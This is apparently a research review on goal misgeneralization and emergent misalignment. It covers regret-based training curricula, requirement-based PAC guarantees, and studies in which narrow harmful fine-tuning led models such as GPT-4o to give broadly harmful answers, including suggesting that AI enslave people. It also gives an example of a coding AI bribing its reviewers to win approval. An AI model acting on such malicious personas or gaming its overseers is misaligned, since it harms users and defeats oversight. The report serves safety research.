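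Longer ordinary training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. This fits the theory, since more training should make ε smaller. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

A harder problem is that the adversary needs a measure of the agent's regret, which depends on the best possible return. Without a way to solve the maze, the researchers estimated regret as the highest return the agent had earned on a level minus its current average return. An agent that has always pursued the proxy goal on a level has never earned a higher return there, so its estimated regret is about zero, however large its true regret is. In Keys and Chests, where agents rarely did well by chance on the distinguishing levels, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than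 ordinary training.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments, because it requires the optimal policy. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels and that this problem worsens in larger environments. They propose a better estimate, but they developed it to make agents more capable, so it would need separate testing on proxy goals.

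Small regret also doesn't guarantee safety. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that comparing an agent with the optimum doesn't separate an imperfect outcome from a harmful one. They suggest two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a city in Minecraft turning into random blocks. An outcome is η-catastrophic if its value falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

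As an invented example, suppose returns run from 0, the worst a malicious agent could do, to 1. If the baseline value is 0.99 and the orthogonal value is 0.97, a policy with a regret of 0.02 scores 0.98, which is halfway from the baseline to catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues argue that the orthogonal value is usually far better than the worst case, so an ε that looks small on the full scale could still be too large.

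### Many requirements instead of one reward

The maze experiments had a reward that was correct in every level. Nobody knows how to write such a reward for a self-driving car. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes using a large collection of specific requirements instead.

They build on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard framework for asking how many examples a method needs to get close to the lowest possible loss with high probability. Ordinary PAC learning has one loss function and one data distribution. Aligned-PAC learning has a distribution 𝒯 over requirements, each consisting of a loss function ℓ, a distribution 𝒟 of situations, and an acceptable loss τ. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call these requirements proxies, but a proxy in their sense is a partial test of what the designer wants, not an unintended goal. The aim is to find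 a model *h* that minimizes the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement:

P<sub>(ℓ, 𝒟, τ) ∼ 𝒯</sub> [ average loss of *h* on 𝒟 > τ ].

For example, one car can have a lower average loss than another because it imitates human drivers slightly better on wide roads, even if it responds worse to rare hazards. If responding to hazards is a separate requirement, better lane-keeping can't make up for failing it. The designer can also give that requirement substantial weight, however rare hazards are on the road. The adversary in the mazes similarly trains the agent mostly on levels that are rare in the original mixture.

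### How many requirements does a learner have to see?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a formula for how many requirements it takes to check a finished model. In one procedure, the tester draws new requirements at random, tries the model on a few new examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes them all. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, and the tester wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a model that violates more than 1% of requirements by a margin of over 0.1. The formula gives 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in total, regardless of the model's size or how it was trained.

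This reasoning fails for requirements used in training, because training selects a model that meets them. The model might have learned what the requirements have in common, or it might satisfy each one separately. The main question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open is how many requirements a learner has to see before it also meets ones it hasn't seen.

Simple bounds exist when the learner chooses from a finite set of models, but a rough calculation shows how weak such a bound can be. If a network has 4.8 million weights, like Brown and Young's maze agents, and stores each in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of about 154 million possible networks. To rule out every network that passes all the training requirements but violates more than 1% of the remaining requirements, the standard argument needs about 10 billion training requirements. Networks usually generalize from far less data than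 such bounds require, presumably because training is more likely to produce some networks than others. A useful answer would therefore need a theory of inductive bias, which this approach was meant to avoid.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method, proxy-boosting. It trains a model on a weighted mix of requirements, increases the weight of those the model satisfies poorly, and repeats. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time it runs. They prove that this system satisfies every training requirement on average over its random choices. The proof assumes that some single model satisfies almost all requirements by a margin and that training finds a nearly optimal model for every weighting. With 600 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, their theorem gives about 30,000 rounds as sufficient, each with its own training problem, though fewer may be enough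 in practice. The proof covers only the requirements used in training.

### Outside the family

Passing the seen requirements is evidence about unseen ones because both come from the same distribution. If every requirement for a CoinRun agent used levels with the coin at the right, an agent that always goes right could pass all 600 tests. The certificate would be correct, but it wouldn't apply to levels with the coin elsewhere. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the chosen distribution, and that many near-duplicate requirements may leave important aspects of a task untested. They suggest using an AI system to generate requirements, but warn that it might share the tested model's blind spots.

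The minimax guarantee has the same limit. An agent with no regret in any maze containing one piece of cheese could do anything in a maze with two pieces or a trap. The inductive bias again determines which of the zero-regret policies results from training.

Adding levels helps only if the reward in them is correct, which the researchers assume. In Shah and colleagues' story of the AI programmer, a developer could add situations where the system can bribe its reviewers. If the reward is the reviewers' approval, a system that bribes them has zero regret, so regret would not lead the adversary to select those situations to correct the system.

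Even so, developers need to know less to use these methods than to make a full prediction. Someone had to build a maze generator that could put the cheese in other squares, but nobody had to program the adversary with the fact that the corner was a proxy goal. A CoinRun developer could similarly vary the coin's position along with the scenery and the enemies, without suspecting that the coin's position matters more. Listing what might vary is still difficult, but it doesn't require knowing how a network will respond to each variation.

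## Can any theory explain broad change after narrow fine-tuning?

The guarantees in the last section hold only for situations that developers include in training. Fine-tuning usually includes very few, because the examples often cover a single subject, such as code or medicine, while users ask about many others. The most studied case of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which a language model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

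### The original experiments

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 coding requests. Each answer was only code, with a security vulnerability that it didn't mention. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Another language model scored the answers for harm and coherence, and the researchers excluded the incoherent ones. GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer before fine-tuning, but afterwards it did so 20% of the time, for example by suggesting that AI should enslave people.

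The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions and the model. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the same experiments gave a rate of only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions. Betley and colleagues found about 50% on their selected questions with the later GPT-4.1, and almost no effect in weaker models.

Control models fine-tuned on secure code for the same 6,000 requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, or models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. These last models learned to write the same answers as the misaligned ones, so the answers alone can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest the cause is the intent that the training examples imply.

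Betley et al. regard emergent misalignment as different from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve a goal. This report's definition of goal misgeneralization also excludes it, because that definition requires a correct training signal and these examples taught the model to write vulnerable code. But as in goal misgeneralization, the training data fit more than one policy. The 6,000 examples are consistent with both "write insecure code, and otherwise answer as before" and "act like someone who means harm". Only questions on other subjects distinguish these policies, and the training data contain none.

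The loss of earlier safety training does not seem to be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning also changed models that never had it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had only been through pretraining, and it became misaligned when they put the questions inside a code template. It gave harmful answers more often than the version with further training, although insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart in that format. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result for a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests.

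### Broad change from data that look harmless

Insecure code is recognisably harmful, but Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on data in which it only had to continue a list of numbers. They generated the continuations with a model they had told to be evil, then removed this instruction from the data. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on these numbers, but showed almost no misalignment after training on numbers from a model given a helpful instruction or no instruction.

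Some of the numbers, such as 666, had sinister associations, which might explain the effect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter test. The numbers in this test came from a model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code, and the researchers removed every sequence containing one of 34 numbers with negative associations. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, which a person reading them would have no reason to expect.

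Human-written data can have a similar effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made two datasets from chemistry questions on an online forum, one with the highest-rated answers and one with the lowest-rated. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. This complicates the intent explanation, because people who write well-rated chemistry answers presumably mean no harm. Anders Woodruff found that fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, has the same kind of effect.

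Zhang and colleagues relate these results to weird generalization, the term Betley and other researchers used in December 2025 for when fine-tuning on narrow behaviour leads to broader behaviour. The broader behaviour need not be harmful, so an explanation that covers only malice would probably miss some cases.

### A character the model already had

One explanation is that a model may already represent a malicious or reckless character after pretraining, because many kinds of people wrote the text it learned from. Strengthening that representation helps the model write insecure code but also affects its answers on other subjects.

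Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. They compared the activity of its 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, selected the 1,000 that looked most relevant, and added each one to the original model's activity. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature was active in all the misaligned models they examined, which had learned bad advice on subjects from health to car maintenance.

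Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. Written answers contain a lot of information about their author, whereas a reward is a single number. OpenAI's o3-mini still became misaligned in many cases when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because training can use a representation the model already has. Some of the models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

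Other researchers reached the same idea in a different way. Chen and colleagues (2025) compute persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the difference between a model's average activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Betley and colleagues cite this work as evidence that adding or subtracting these vectors changes how misaligned a model becomes.

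These methods show that a character representation can control misalignment, but most of the evidence comes from models that had already changed. Nadaf looked for the representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in its activity reflects the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subjects, including code, and reduced the differences in each to four directions out of 5,120. The directions from different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would, and were mostly distinct from directions for writing style.

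Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activity at every step. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The broad change may therefore depend on the character representation, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, where its score fell from 0.90 to zero. Removing the directions may have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice at all, in which case the experiment doesn't show why advice on one subject affects the others.

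Nadaf worked alone, on a single model. The persona direction also may not be a simple control for misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt, whose experiments Nadaf cites, steered a smaller model away from that direction during fine-tuning, and its misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the optimizer compensated for the steering. They trained only one model of each kind, so the size of the change is uncertain.

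If one representation controls misalignment, training might be able to remove it as easily as it produces it. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very quick realignment, but traced most of it to the length of the training responses. After the researchers equalised the lengths without changing the meaning, repeated training could make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Quick realignment is therefore weak evidence that one representation controls misalignment, at least until other experiments control for length.

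### A broad solution that is easier to reach

Another explanation is that training can change a model's behaviour everywhere more easily than in one subject. Zhang and colleagues credit Soligo and colleagues (2026) with showing this through measures of efficiency and stability.

The two-cue calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose fine-tuning can change two weights, both of which start at zero. One makes advice more reckless on every subject, and its input is 2. The other acts only on medical questions, and its input is 1. All the training examples are medical and require a total push towards recklessness of 1. Gradient descent then ends with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, as before. On a question about cars, only the general input is active, so the push is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, or 80% of the push on medical questions.

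Changing only the medical weight would fit the examples equally well and leave the advice about cars unchanged. But that weight would have to be 1, which makes the sum of squares five times as large. If the two inputs had the same scale, half the change would still carry over. In this toy model, the theory predicts broad change by default. The change stays narrow only if the general input has a scale of zero or the data include questions on other subjects with ordinary answers. However, the scales are invented, and the real ones can't be derived from the theory.

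Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed and tested a related explanation. The original experiments on open models used LoRA, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called the rank. Cundy suggested that a small add-on can't build new features for writing insecure code, so training strengthens a character that the model already has. If so, misalignment should be low at very small ranks, where the model can learn little, peak at intermediate ranks, and fall at large ones, where the add-on is big enough to learn the specific skill.

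Across 18 ranks from 2 to 512, average misalignment did peak at an intermediate rank of about 50. Cundy stresses that the evidence is noisy, since only about 2% of answers were misaligned and two questions accounted for most of the effect. Some misalignment also remained at the largest ranks. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of their models and still got broad misalignment. LoRA's limited capacity is therefore not necessary for the effect, though the optimizer might favour the broad solution even with all the weights available.

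Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution. If several solutions fit the harmful examples, some way of training might reach one without changing the model's behavior on other subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, varying the learning-rate schedule, and looked for any run that had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another run.

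With only 24 test questions, they found such pairs with gaps of up to about 19 points on a 100-point scale, but these gaps mostly disappeared with more questions. With 200 or 320 questions, the largest sets, the biggest gap was between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Training loss remained a good guide to misalignment. Its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84 on the 320 questions about harmful topics and 0.51 on 200 general questions, so models that had learned their bad financial advice better tended to give worse answers elsewhere.

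This search doesn't show that a narrow solution is unavailable. It covered one model and one dataset, and the runs differed only in their schedule of step sizes. Nothing in those schedules favours a narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues say the runs may have ended in the same local minimum of the loss, or in different ones that all cause broad misalignment. Both possibilities fit the claim that the broad solution is easier to reach, but neither explains why it is easier.

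Stopping training early doesn't seem to separate the two behaviours either. Betley and colleagues tested an open model every 10 training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code differed in how they wrote code before their answers to unrelated questions clearly diverged, at around step 40. But the models kept improving at the coding task after that, so stopping at step 40 would leave a model that had only partly learned it.

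### Similarity to the training prompts

The fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to only some prompts, although the character and easy-solution explanations both suggest it would give them to all prompts. Li and colleagues tried to explain which prompts draw harmful answers, using only the model as it was before fine-tuning.

They tested 12 combinations of six open models and four harmful datasets (insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice). The test prompts were 822 real user messages to chatbots. They selected messages that a model instructed to be evil could answer harmfully, since a request such as a simple translation leaves little room for harm.

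For each prompt, they recorded the activity in one layer of the original model at the last token, the final word or part of a word. They did the same for the training prompts and averaged the results to get a centre point. The distance of a test prompt from the training data is then

distance = 1 − cos(prompt activity, centre of the training prompts).

A distance of 0 means the two patterns of activity point in the same direction, and a distance of 1 means they are at right angles. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the harmfulness of each fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and compared each bin's average score with its distance.

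Prompts close to the training data drew more harmful answers in all 12 combinations. The Spearman correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness fell steadily with distance. For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern wasn't there before fine-tuning.

That is a real forecast of behaviour outside the training distribution, but the figure of −0.73 overstates how well it works for a single prompt. Averaging over 20 prompts removes much of the variation between them, and 822 prompts leave only about 42 bins. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the best correlation for each model, which could only be identified after seeing the results. The correlation held across many other layers, though, so this choice probably affects its size more than its existence. The result also depends on how distance is measured.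 For Google's Gemma model trained on insecure code, straight-line distance gave a correlation with the opposite sign.

The harmfulness scores are also uncertain. The researchers rated 200 answers themselves, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.60) with GPT-5.4's. Two other language models agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well. Random errors in the scores would normally weaken a correlation, so they are unlikely to have produced the pattern by themselves. But GPT-5.4 could still have distorted the pattern if it tended to overrate the harmfulness of answers to certain kinds of prompt.

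Part of the correlation for the three advice datasets may come from open-endedness, because open-ended prompts were closer to the training data and also give a model more freedom to be harmful. For insecure code, Li and colleagues found no strong link between distance and open-endedness, but the correlation remained.

### The same content in a different format

Bad advice usually comes as a conversation, like most test questions, whereas insecure code comes as a program. To test whether format matters, Li and colleagues rewrote the training data without changing the content. They turned bad medical advice and unpopular tastes into short programs that return the same statements, and turned the insecure code into conversations. In each case, data in the form of advice caused much more misalignment than data in the form of code, and the average drop from advice to code was 52.5%.

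This fits the earlier finding by Betley and colleagues that their models gave harmful answers more often when a question looked like the training data. After training on number sequences, misalignment was strongest when the questions had the same structure as the sequences. After training on insecure code, asking for the answer in a Python template raised the rate of harmful answers in every model, including some that had seemed unaffected.

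The test questions were conversational, so training on code-like data may have moved some of the harmful behaviour to code-like prompts, which the test didn't include. The 52.5% drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training on code changed the models only about half as much. If the behaviour did move, a developer who relied on ordinary questions would have overestimated the model's safety.

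Similarity to the training data is worse at explaining the effects of small changes to a prompt. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the original eight questions, which barely changes their meaning. Harmfulness scores for different versions of the same question still typically spread over 50 to 75 points out of 100. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these differences, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12.

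They did better with a direction fitted to the results of fine-tuning. This was the direction in the original model's activity on the 822 prompts that best predicted how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Projections onto it correlated with the effect of the random tokens (0.53 to 0.75) and with the effect of paraphrasing the questions (0.33 to 0.42). But finding this direction requires the fine-tuned model's scores, so it helps to predict how a finished model will react to new prompts, not what fine-tuning will do.

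### Do the explanations conflict?

Li and colleagues argue that their results count against the persona explanation and that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a generally evil character. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were either told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. Averaged over four models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples.

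With the instruction, the correlation varied widely around its average. It was −0.66 in one model, almost the same as for that model after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in another. So an evil instruction doesn't produce one pattern that we can compare with fine-tuning. The comparison is good evidence against an all-or-nothing switch, but much weaker evidence against a character representation that fine-tuning strengthens most on prompts resembling the training data, because that would also produce a correlation with distance.

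Li and colleagues have stronger evidence about shared directions. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful data end up with very similar "misalignment directions" in their activity. Li and colleagues found this for datasets with a similar format. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing a misalignment direction is supposed to make a model safer, and removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. But removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised that rate to 15.3%.

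This partly conflicts with Nadaf's finding that the four subjects, including code, share most of their persona directions. But Nadaf derived those directions from instructions to an unchanged model, while Li and colleagues derived theirs from fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models that Nadaf compared had learned medical, financial and sports advice, and their directions were very similar. Li and colleagues would expect this, since these datasets share a format.

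Zhang and colleagues combine the explanations by suggesting that the training answers determine the direction in which the model changes, and that a prompt's overlap with the training prompts determines how far its representation moves in that direction. They tested this by comparing activity before and after fine-tuning in three combinations of model, training data and test questions. Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning shifted more like them. A fitted curve accounted for 84% of the variation in one layer but only 26% in another, compared with 3% to 4% when they measured overlap with random directions.

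This seems to be the most plausible account so far. It would explain why harmful behaviour appears on unrelated subjects and why it is uneven, whether or not we call the shared direction a character. But Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between shifts in activity, which is only indirect evidence about what the models say, and they used two closely related models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for broad generalization as still contested, because the studies use different models and training setups, so their explanations can't be tested against one another. It also cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can substantially change the measured misalignment.

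### What researchers predicted before training

Betley and colleagues did not predict emergent misalignment, and they write that it surprised even researchers in the field. Later studies made more specific predictions. Some of these predictions use only the model and the data before fine-tuning, while others also need results from the fine-tuned model.

| Study | What it predicted | Inputs | Result |
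| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Which prompts draw the most harmful answers | Original model's activity on the training and test prompts | Average rank correlation of −0.73, for bins of prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Alignment score on each question | Original or pretrained model's activity, and the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions | 22% to 52% of the variation |
| Nadaf | Change in the model's preference for harmful answers on each group of questions | Gradients at the first step of fine-tuning | Correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 |
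| Cundy | Misalignment highest at intermediate ranks | A hypothesis about limited capacity | Peak at a rank of about 50, with a lot of noise |

Only Zhang and colleagues' predictions need scores from the fine-tuned model. They fitted a formula to the scores on some questions and tested it on the rest, so a developer would have to fine-tune the model before making predictions. They also point out that the original model can't fully determine the pattern of scores across questions, because fine-tuning on different datasets produced different patterns.

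Li and colleagues' forecast has a different gap because it uses the training prompts but not the answers. The secure and insecure versions of the code dataset contain the same 6,000 requests, so every test prompt is equally far from both, but only the insecure version makes a model misaligned. The distance therefore predicts where a harmful change would appear but not whether one will occur, which is what a developer with a new dataset most needs to know.

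Nadaf's method does use the answers. At the first step of fine-tuning, it compares the change the training data would make to each weight with the change that would make the model favour harmful answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers slightly more than the same code requested for an educational purpose. The difference was about 7% of the push they shared, and the push was stronger without the educational purpose for 69% of the question groups. The measurement also predicted fairly well which groups would change most over the next 375 steps.

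But the measurement didn't predict which data are dangerous. Ordinary chat data pushed the model towards harmful answers more than insecure code did, and scrambled code pushed it even more. The difference between insecure code and the educational version also didn't show up in what the models wrote. After 375 training steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version, which is the reverse of the original finding. The measurement mostly predicted how easily training in general could change the answers to each group of questions.

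Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before their usual test questions did. The feature is useful as an early warning, but using it requires examining a model that has already started to change.

### Did anyone use the theories?

None of these forecasts comes from a theory of simplicity, kernels or singular learning. Zhang and colleagues chose their inputs by measuring what correlates with misalignment, and Li and colleagues took their distance measure from work on selecting training data. Cundy uses the idea that gradient descent favours simple solutions only as a reason to think that the effect could extend beyond LoRA. Nobody in these studies calculated the description lengths of "be harmful" and "be harmful about medicine", and the result would depend on the description language, as it does for "go right" and "get the coin".

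Some of the measurements still resemble quantities in the theories. Li and colleagues' distance measures similarity between inputs, as in kernel regression, but it has no formula for turning similarities and training answers into a prediction. Nadaf's comparison at the first step is closer to the neural tangent kernel, because it multiplies two sets of sensitivities to the weights and adds up the results. In that theory, the similarities stay fixed during training, so the first step would largely determine the outcome. The forecast from the first step did stay equally good from step 20 to step 375. But it failed to rank the datasets, so it leaves out something important, perhaps because a language model's features change during longer training.

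Singular learning theory seems well suited to predicting whether fine-tuning finds a narrow or a broad solution. If both fit the harmful training data equally well and the broad one has the lower LLC, the theory would predict emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues' measure of stability may be related to the LLC, which tends to be low for solutions that tolerate changes to their weights.

Nadaf measured how the loss rises as the weights move along the persona directions, which bears on part of this idea. If the loss barely rose, fine-tuning could easily shift a model's character. Along such a flat direction, the loss might rise with the fourth power of the distance instead of the square. Nadaf estimated the power as 2.001, about the same as for random directions, while a test case built with a fourth power correctly gave 4.00. The loss also rose about seven times as steeply along the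 persona directions as along random ones. So in this model, flat directions do not explain why character changes so easily. However, Nadaf measured the loss around the model before fine-tuning, and comparing LLCs would require both a narrowly and a broadly misaligned model that fit the same harmful examples.

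## What would a theory have to predict to settle the question?

The forecasts of emergent misalignment came from measurements of particular models, not from a general theory. *Position*, which argues that a science of AI has to study training itself, finds the same gap across the field. Researchers describe a model's behaviour in detail after training but rarely predict it beforehand. The main exception is the scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's final loss from its size and computing budget. Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs and spot problems early. A theory of learned goals would have to make similar advance predictions about behaviour outside the training distribution.

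### Six requirements

The theory has to find the candidate goals itself, whereas researchers supplied them in nearly all the experiments so far. In the yellow-line mazes, for example, it would have to produce the goal "whatever shows up in the green grid" from only the training levels and the network. Comparing "yellow" with "line" would not be enough, however accurate the comparison.

The theory also has to rank the candidate goals before training, based on the data, the architecture and the optimizer. It passes if it correctly predicts whether replacing gradient descent with Adam changes the favoured cue. It fails if researchers call a goal "simple" only after seeing agents learn it, or if its quantities can be measured only in agents already trained on the ambiguous task. Measuring how fast a network learns each cue separately seems acceptable, since that doesn't reveal the outcome when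 the cues compete.

The theory has to give its ranking as probabilities across seeds. If 70 of 100 agents seek the gem, a forecast of about 70% passes, while a forecast that only names the gem fails, even though it is right about most agents. The differences between seeds may not be pure noise. *Position* cites work on models near the point of acquiring a new ability, where seeds fall into clusters that generalize differently.

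The theory must predict how much training data must distinguish the goals to reverse their ranking. Displacing the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, whereas ordinary training in the corner maze needed about 10%. To pass, a theory must predict both figures roughly from descriptions of the two games, not just that more such data helps.

Most modern models go through several stages of training, so a theory has to predict the effect of the whole sequence, including what remains of an early preference after later training and whether reversing the stages would change the result. It can't consider only the last stage, and it can't treat all training methods alike, because supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers removed a political preference that DPO left nearly intact.

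Finally, the forecasts have to hold for larger networks. The best precedent concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes a way of scaling networks that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as they get wider, so developers can find a good value on a small network and reuse it on a large one. A theory of goals would meet this requirement if constants measured on small agents also worked for large ones.

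### Registering forecasts before training

An earlier competition suggests how to score such theories. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules of the contest, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. Each entry was a program that took a trained image classifier and its training data and returned a number meant to be higher for classifiers with a larger gap between training and test error. The classifiers all fitted their training data closely, but their test accuracy could differ by up to 20 points.

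The organisers kept the final networks secret and allowed each team one final submission. Their weak baseline was the VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity, and their strong baseline was the true gap with noise added. Their scoring measured how much an entry helped predict the gap once settings such as the network's depth were known, so an entry couldn't win just by tracking depth.

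The contest was limited as a test of theories about learned goals because entrants examined networks that were already trained, and the generalization gap they predicted was for new data of the same kind as the training data. An entry could also do well without a theory. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (Mežnar and Škrlj, 2020) describes an entry that came eighth by automatically searching for the best combination of simple measures.

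A test of theories about learned goals could keep the secrecy and the baselines but move the deadline to before training. Suppose organisers build 40 small environments in which at least two goals earn the same or nearly the same reward. Some include a known share of levels that separate the goals, and others have two training stages. Entrants receive the code that generates the training levels, the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training. Before training starts, each entrant gives a third party a program that predicts, for any test level, the probability of each place where the agent could end up.

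The organisers then train 100 agents per environment, changing only the seed, and run them on secret test levels. These levels vary everything in the environment, including backgrounds and colour channels, so an entrant who has overlooked a candidate goal will lose points. If each agent takes 40 minutes of GPU time, as in the yellow-line mazes, training all 4,000 would take about two weeks on eight GPUs. A separate group of environments would use larger networks, including language models, and need much more compute.

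The score would be the average negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what each agent did, so lower is better. If 70% of agents go to the gem and 30% to the line, a forecast of 70% for the gem scores 0.61 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69. A forecast of 99% scores 1.39, so too much confidence in the more common outcome can score worse than a forecast of 50%.

Every theory would have to beat two simple rules. The first predicts that the network will follow the most salient cue. The organisers would measure salience separately from the result, by training networks on each cue alone and picking the cue that they learn in the fewest steps. The second predicts, for each test screen, the move that was best on the most similar training screen. In CoinRun, a screen with the coin in the middle closely resembles the same screen without it, so this rule predicts that the agent will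 go right. A version of the second rule has had some success with language models, which gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data.

Both rules name a single winner, so the organisers would give each a fixed confidence, fitted on practice environments with public results. Brown and Young have published their data and invited others to improve on their predictions, so their 298 agents could serve as practice. The two rules should disagree in many of the test environments, because a theory gains little credit for predicting what both rules already predict. The contest should also have a strong baseline, as the 2020 contest did. The organisers could train ten extra agents per environment and use their behaviour as a forecast. A theory that matched this forecast would be about as informative as a small experiment.

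### What would count for or against a theory

If a theory and a simple rule were equally good, the theory would have less than a 1% chance of beating the rule in 28 or more of the 40 environments. Beating both rules that often would therefore be strong evidence that the theory has real predictive power.

Accurate predictions alone would not show that the theory explains anything. *Position* points out that we can predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what drives it. Some tests should therefore use an architecture, optimizer or type of cue that was absent from the practice environments. A theory that derives its predictions from these factors should still work, but a fitted curve would probably need new measurements.

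A confident forecast that turns out wrong would count heavily against a theory. If a theory gives agents a 95% chance of going to the line and 80 of 100 go to the gem, a revised version should get no credit until it correctly predicts what agents do in a new environment. A theory that does only as well as the nearest-example rule might be true, but it would not improve the forecast. If a theory allows either outcome, as the margin theorems for deep networks do, the organisers should score it as if it had given each outcome a 50% chance.

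Small mazes may be an unfair test for some theories. Simon and colleagues expect theirs to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. Success or failure in a 5-by-5 maze would then be weak evidence about how well the theory applies to language models. Theorists should state before training which environments their theory covers, so that they can't exclude the failures afterwards.

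### How precise does a safety forecast have to be?

Average scores can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one request out of a million, or about ten times a day if it handles ten million requests daily. A forecast of one in a billion is too low by a factor of 1,000, but it worsens the score by only about 0.000006. Forecasting 60% for a choice the model makes half the time worsens it by 0.02, over 3,000 times as much. An entrant could therefore win while badly underestimating the risk of disaster.

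Correlations have the same problem. Suppose a forecast ranks 822 prompts perfectly by how harmful the answers will be, except that it ranks the most harmful one as the safest. Its rank correlation is still 0.99. A correlation also stays the same if every failure rate is 100 times higher than expected. The correlation that Li and colleagues found can help a tester decide where to look, but can't show that a model is safe.

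The 100 agents in one environment would also probably not include a dangerous kind that only one seed in 500 produces, so the organisers could pool the agents from all the environments. If a theory predicted a rate of one in 500 in every environment, about eight of the 4,000 agents should be of this kind, and finding none would be strong evidence against the theory.

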